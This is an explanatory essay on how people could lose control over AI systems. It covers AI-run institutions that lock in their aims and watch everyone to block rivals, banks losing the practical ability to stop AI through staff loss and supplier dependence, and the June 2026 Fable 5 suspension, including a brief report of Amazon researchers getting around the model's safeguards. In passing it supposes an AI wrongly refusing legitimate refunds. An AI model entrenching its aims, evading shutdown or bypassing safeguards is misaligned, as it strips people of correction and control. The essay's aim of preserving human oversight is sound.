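Children have neither votes nor wages. In Britain in 2023–24, about 31% of children lived in households below the official relative poverty line after housing costs, compared with about 16% of pensioners, who can vote. Child poverty has many causes, including parents' low earnings, but the gap is what we would expect if votes mattered. Children still get schools, doctors and courts that protect their inheritances, because parents care about them and adults expect to need the next generation's work.

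People with little leverage can be fairly safe, which is evidence against the idea that rights lose all their force when nobody needs the holder. But they are safe largely because other people who care about them have leverage. A retired employee's children can vote, strike or take a pension fund to court. If AI replaced everybody at once, her children would have as little leverage as she does. AI systems would also lack younger workers' selfish reason for protecting pensions, which is that the workers expect to grow old themselves.

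If developers managed to build affection and fairness into AI, these might still protect people. Hanson's argument about integration suggests that people would be safer if AI systems had many separate dealings with them than if a few systems dealt mainly with one another.

### Institutions that never change their aims

If people lost their influence, they might not regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. In the past, people have usually had some way to do so, because institutions run by people change as staff retire, successors with different values replace them, and rulers die.

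*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could end this. It assumes AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and describes how an institution run by such AI could keep the same aims for millions of years:

1. It stores its aims as digital minds that can judge new situations, with copies in many places and error correction to repair damaged data.
2. For important decisions, it starts a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no experiences that could have changed its values.
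3. It removes random errors by asking many copies with slightly different backgrounds and following the majority.
4. It watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival institution or weapons of mass destruction.

Majority voting among copies of a mind can be very effective. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of getting a decision wrong, the majority in a group of five will be wrong about 0.9% of the time, and the majority in a group of 21 about once in 700,000 decisions. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that was in the original mind, since every copy would share it.

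*AGI and Lock-in* claims that an institution run by AI could remain stable for millions of years, but it does not predict that anyone will set one up. Developers would first have to learn how to give AI the aims they intended. The claim also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. In practice, such an institution could be much less stable, because its owners might keep updating the software.

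Fixing a court system's aims could prevent it from correcting unjust rulings. In 1896 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation, but in 1954 it ruled that the same words forbade segregated public schools. By then, lawyers had spent decades challenging the earlier ruling, and all the judges who had made it had left the court. If software had consulted a fresh copy of an 1896 judge for every difficult case, the schools would probably have stayed segregated.

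The same methods could protect people. An institution could permanently guarantee that the retired employee keeps her flat, or that voters make the important decisions. *AGI and Lock-in* lists democratic decision-making among the aims that an institution could preserve. Guaranteeing that voters decide is safer, since it lets them correct the other rules. But the rule's designers would have to settle in advance who counts as a voter, and if AI systems could vote, they might outvote people in every election.

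## Stopping or replacing an AI system that an institution relies on

When voters change an institution's rules, someone may need to switch off the software that applies the old ones. A bank's contract may let its directors stop an AI system at any time, but whether they can use that right depends on how stopping it would immediately affect the bank's customers.

Suppose a bank uses AI to clear 50,000 payment queries a day, such as requests to trace a missing transfer or return a duplicate one. The bank has kept 40 employees who can each clear 100 queries a day by hand. If the directors stop the AI, these employees can clear 4,000 queries a day, or 8% of the total. The backlog then grows by 46,000 a day and reaches 138,000 after three days.

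The queue remains after the AI returns. If the AI can then handle 60,000 queries a day and the staff keep helping, the queue shrinks by 14,000 a day and disappears after about ten days. If the AI was already working at its limit before the stop, the staff would have to clear the queue alone, which would take almost five weeks. Customers with missing money also tend to ask again, so the real queue would probably be longer.

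### How the option to stop disappears

Suppose a bank had 200 employees handling 20,000 queries a day when it bought an AI system to take over the work. For the first few months, stopping the system would have been easy because those employees could have taken the work back over a weekend.

The staff then leave, since their salaries usually make up much of the savings the bank hoped for. According to the newsletter AI Pulse Daily Brief, Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that the European Banking Authority was coordinating with national supervisors on human oversight of AI while Standard Chartered, HSBC and Nordea pursued AI-linked job cuts.

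The bank also rebuilds its records and procedures around the AI system and stops paying for the old case-handling screens. Managers add new refund rules to the AI's instructions but forget to update the staff manual. After two years, the 40 remaining employees might need weeks of preparation before they could each clear 100 queries a day.

Customers ask more questions because the answers are instant. If the number of questions rises from 20,000 to 50,000 a day, rehiring everyone who left would provide enough staff to answer only 40% of them.

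Finally, the bank may have few other suppliers to turn to. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of this problem among financial firms, technology companies and other experts. Members who had studied it said firms had limited alternatives for both AI models and the computing power to run them. Their evidence was a survey of their own professional network, so it is only a rough guide. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC’s April Warning* reports that the three largest cloud providers hold 73% of financial firms' AI infrastructure.

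The contract hasn't changed since the directors signed it, but their right to stop the system has become nominal if their operations managers can always reply that 46,000 customers a day would have to wait. The supplier can also raise its price. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate work to AI can keep control if they retain effective decision rights, other options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The bank had all of these in its first months and lost most of them without deciding to.

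### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 many organisations lost an AI system with almost no notice. Anthropic had released two versions of a new Claude model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

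Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same ones. When the US government ordered limits on foreign access, Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check customers' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (The Star, *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

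The best evidence of the effect on users comes from software. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and checked which Claude model was named in the descriptions of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The share naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and 74.6% of those made during the suspension named Opus 4.8, an older Claude model that Anthropic had left running.

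The developers did not slow down during the suspension, when they each opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release and 5.2 after the suspension. The share of pull requests merged into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3), which could easily be chance. Merging is a weak measure of quality, because in a sample of the pull requests, developers merged 95% of their own. Most of the developers' pull requests had no mention of Claude, so Hua could not tell whether they had written some of them with another company's AI.

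This was an easy test of losing a supplier. Three days is too short a time for an institution to dismiss staff, discard old records and forget a procedure. The substitute was also familiar, came from the same company and worked with the same tools. A bank that had relied on Fable 5 for three years and lost every Anthropic model at once would have found the loss much harder to handle.

Security teams complained more than one would expect from the developers' figures. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A former White House cyber official said the halt would cut short companies' experiments in finding vulnerabilities with Mythos. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s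 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* reported that some customers sought refunds. These are complaints rather than measured losses, and little is known about how the withdrawal affected banks, courts or public services.

Models Meet Money's *The Dependency Inside the Placement Decision*, a commentary on the withdrawal, argues that whether the institution can still do the work matters more than who turned the system off. That is right about continuity, but who turned it off matters a great deal for control. A bank that stops its own system can choose a quiet weekend and prepare its staff. A European customer of Anthropic could not choose the day or even read the order, which the US government had not published when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared.

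The model also came back slightly different. Anthropic had added a filter against the technique Amazon found. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed them to Opus 4.8. Customers face such changes even when no government is involved. Soto Valero (2026), in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, points out that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, and that suppliers retire models on a published schedule. He recommends testing each new version before relying on it and planning the exit in advance.

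### What financial regulators require

Banks have to plan for such losses by law. In 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers all their information technology, including AI. Apart from some exemptions for small firms, they must:

- keep backup capacity and written recovery procedures;
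- test their continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch from the main system to the backup;
- have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function;
- build network connections that staff can cut instantly to stop a problem from spreading.

The European Union also told the regulators who wrote the detailed testing rules to consider a supplier's insolvency and, where relevant, political risks in the supplier's home country. A European bank that took these risks seriously before June 2026 would have had a plan for an American order against an American AI company.

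The Bank of England requires each bank to identify its important business services, meaning the services to customers whose disruption could threaten the bank's own soundness or the financial system. For each one, the bank must set an impact tolerance, the most disruption it could accept, expressed at least partly as a length of time. Since March 2025, British banks have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. Raconteur notes that regulators can also directly oversee outside suppliers whose failure could affect many financial firms.

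Suppose the bank in the example had set a tolerance of two days for answering a query. Staff who took the oldest queries first would clear 12,000 of the first day's 50,000 by the end of the third day. The other 38,000 would have waited at least two days, so the bank would have to improve its fallback, a tested way to keep the service going when the usual system stops. It could hire people or pay for a second AI system. Neither set of rules generally requires people to be able to do the work by hand.

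Both sets of rules also mainly concern whether a service continues. A bank could meet its tolerance by making its AI so reliable that it almost never stopped, but its directors would have even less experience of stopping it on purpose. DORA's requirement for exit strategies comes closer to protecting their ability to do so, because a bank must plan how it would leave a supplier.

Banks usually give their test results to auditors and supervisors, so the public learns little about how often the plans work. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* says that many exit programmes fail to show that a service would survive the move, but gives no count. It attributes these failures to lawyers finishing the contract early and leaving the operations staff with an unworkable timetable.

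In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform. The data transferred correctly, but the platform immediately began to fail, and many customers could not use their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million, partly for poorly managing the risks from its main technology supplier. TSB had planned the move for years and chosen the date, whereas Anthropic's customers had no warning.

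### What the remedies cost

Keeping enough staff to do everything by hand is too expensive for most institutions. If an employee costs €60,000 a year, the bank's 40 cost €2.4 million, while the 500 it would need to clear every query would cost €30 million. Paying for all 500 would leave the bank little reason to have bought the AI.

A small team is still worth far more than its 8% of the work, because it can train others. Suppose each employee can train one recruit in three months. A team of 40 would double every quarter and pass 500 within a year. A team of five would need 21 months, and a bank with nobody left would first have to find someone who knew the job. Keeping 40 people would therefore let the bank reverse its decision to automate within a year, although a three-day stop would still harm it.

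To stay in practice, these employees could work elsewhere in the bank and spend one day in 20 handling queries without the AI's help. Together they would handle 200 queries a day, or 0.4% of the total, and their time on queries would cost about €120,000 a year.

The bank has to switch the AI off to find out whether the whole department can manage without it, because practice with individual queries doesn't show this. A full-day drill would leave 46,000 customers waiting, and the backlog would take more than three days to clear, so managers will be tempted to talk through the plan in a meeting instead. A two-hour drill is a reasonable compromise. If queries arrive evenly around the clock, about 4,200 would come in and the staff could clear 1,000 of them. The AI would then need a few hours to clear the remaining 3,200. Even a short drill could reveal, for example, that the staff's login page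 depends on the same AI supplier.

Written recovery procedures take little work to produce but are easy to neglect, and AWS lacked them for part of its 2025 outage. If a bank publishes its procedures, customers, regulators and a replacement supplier can prepare too. Attackers can also read them, so the bank may have to leave out some technical details. The bank must also revise the procedures whenever the AI changes, and keep a copy that staff can open when its own systems are down.

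Someone on duty also needs the authority to stop the system without first calling a meeting, and clear guidance on when to use it, which Knight Capital's staff lacked. Suppose the bank's AI may be refunding the wrong people. Let p be the chance that it really is faulty, L the loss that a stop would prevent if so, and C the cost of the stop. Stopping makes sense when:

p × L > C

If L is €5 million and C is €500,000, the employee should stop the system once she thinks a fault is more than 10% likely. If a better fallback reduces the cost of a stop to €50,000, the threshold falls to 1%. Retained staff and drills therefore make her right to halt the system more useful, because she can act on weaker evidence. She will also sometimes stop a system that was working properly. If her managers punish her for that, she will wait for proof, and the bank will lose the benefit of having given her that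 right.

### When the work is too fast or too large for people

Human fallback can fail because there is too much work or because each task must be done too quickly for people. Too much work is the easier problem, because the bank could do less of it during a stop. Suppose 60% of the queries only ask where a payment is, which a simple program can answer by looking up its status. That leaves 20,000 queries. If half of those can wait a week, 10,000 are urgent, and the 40 employees can clear 40% of them. The bank would need 100 people to clear all the urgent queries, compared with 500 for everything. It would have to prepare the simple program and a menu for sorting queries in advance, since the AI that usually sorts them would be off.

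Extra staff cannot help when a decision must be made within seconds. European banks must complete an instant payment within ten seconds, so employees cannot check each one for fraud. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give the example of balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, where they accept full automation if it works within preset safety limits and has a fallback. They would require a person's approval before high-consequence actions, such as reconfiguring a service to restore it, and would have people set the goals and limits in a crisis.

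Members of the Bank of England's consortium also said that keeping a human in the loop "may not be practical in all contexts". They suggested more exercises that simulate failures, because an outage at a supplier could spread through the financial system within minutes. One member wanted kill switches for AI agents that drive the behaviour of many customers at once.

A kill switch is safe only if the institution knows what happens after someone uses it. A bank that stops its AI system can refuse instant payments for an hour, or allow only those under €100 to accounts the customer has paid before. Fixed rules like these are crude, but people can understand them and agree on them beforehand. A grid operator has to balance supply and demand continuously, so the replacement must be running before anyone stops the main system. In both cases, people are much too slow to do the system's work themselves,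 but they can still decide when to switch.

### A second AI system as the fallback

Unlike human staff, a second AI system can match the first one's speed and volume, so the directors can stop one system without leaving 46,000 people waiting. Having a second system also reduces the first supplier's leverage.

The protection this gives depends on whether the two systems fail independently. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at the same time for only 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each system's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as the same cloud provider, both are down together for about nine and a half hours a year.

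Separate suppliers often share such causes. Research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen found that apparently independent AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). Two American suppliers are also both subject to the authority of the Commerce Department. A bank that trains its second system on the first one's answers will copy some of the first one's mistakes.

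The second supplier needs spare capacity too. Suppose two companies each serve half the market and could handle 25% more work than they do. If one fails, the other can take on only a quarter of the failed company's work. A bank that wants guaranteed access to a backup therefore has to pay for capacity it rarely uses. Capacity was less of a problem in June 2026, presumably because Anthropic could run Opus 4.8 on the computers that had been running Fable 5.

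A model that the bank downloads and runs on its own machines avoids some of these difficulties, because no supplier can withdraw it remotely. But the bank has to buy the machines and employ people to maintain them. The model may also be weaker than the best available, though that might matter little for routine queries. Opus 4.8 scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on a coding benchmark, but the developers Hua studied worked just as fast with it.

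A second AI system keeps the service going, but the directors still need staff who can tell whether its answers are right. If they stopped the first system because it had refused legitimate refunds, the second might refuse them too. The bank could have both systems process every query and send their disagreements to its staff, which would roughly double the computing cost. If the systems disagreed on 2% of queries, staff would have 1,000 disagreements a day to review, enough work for ten employees. The other 30 could check a random sample of 3,000 queries on which the systems agreed. If 0.5% of those answers were wrong and the staff recognised every mistake, they would find about 15 shared errors a day. The checking would also keep them in practice in case the bank needed to stop both systems.
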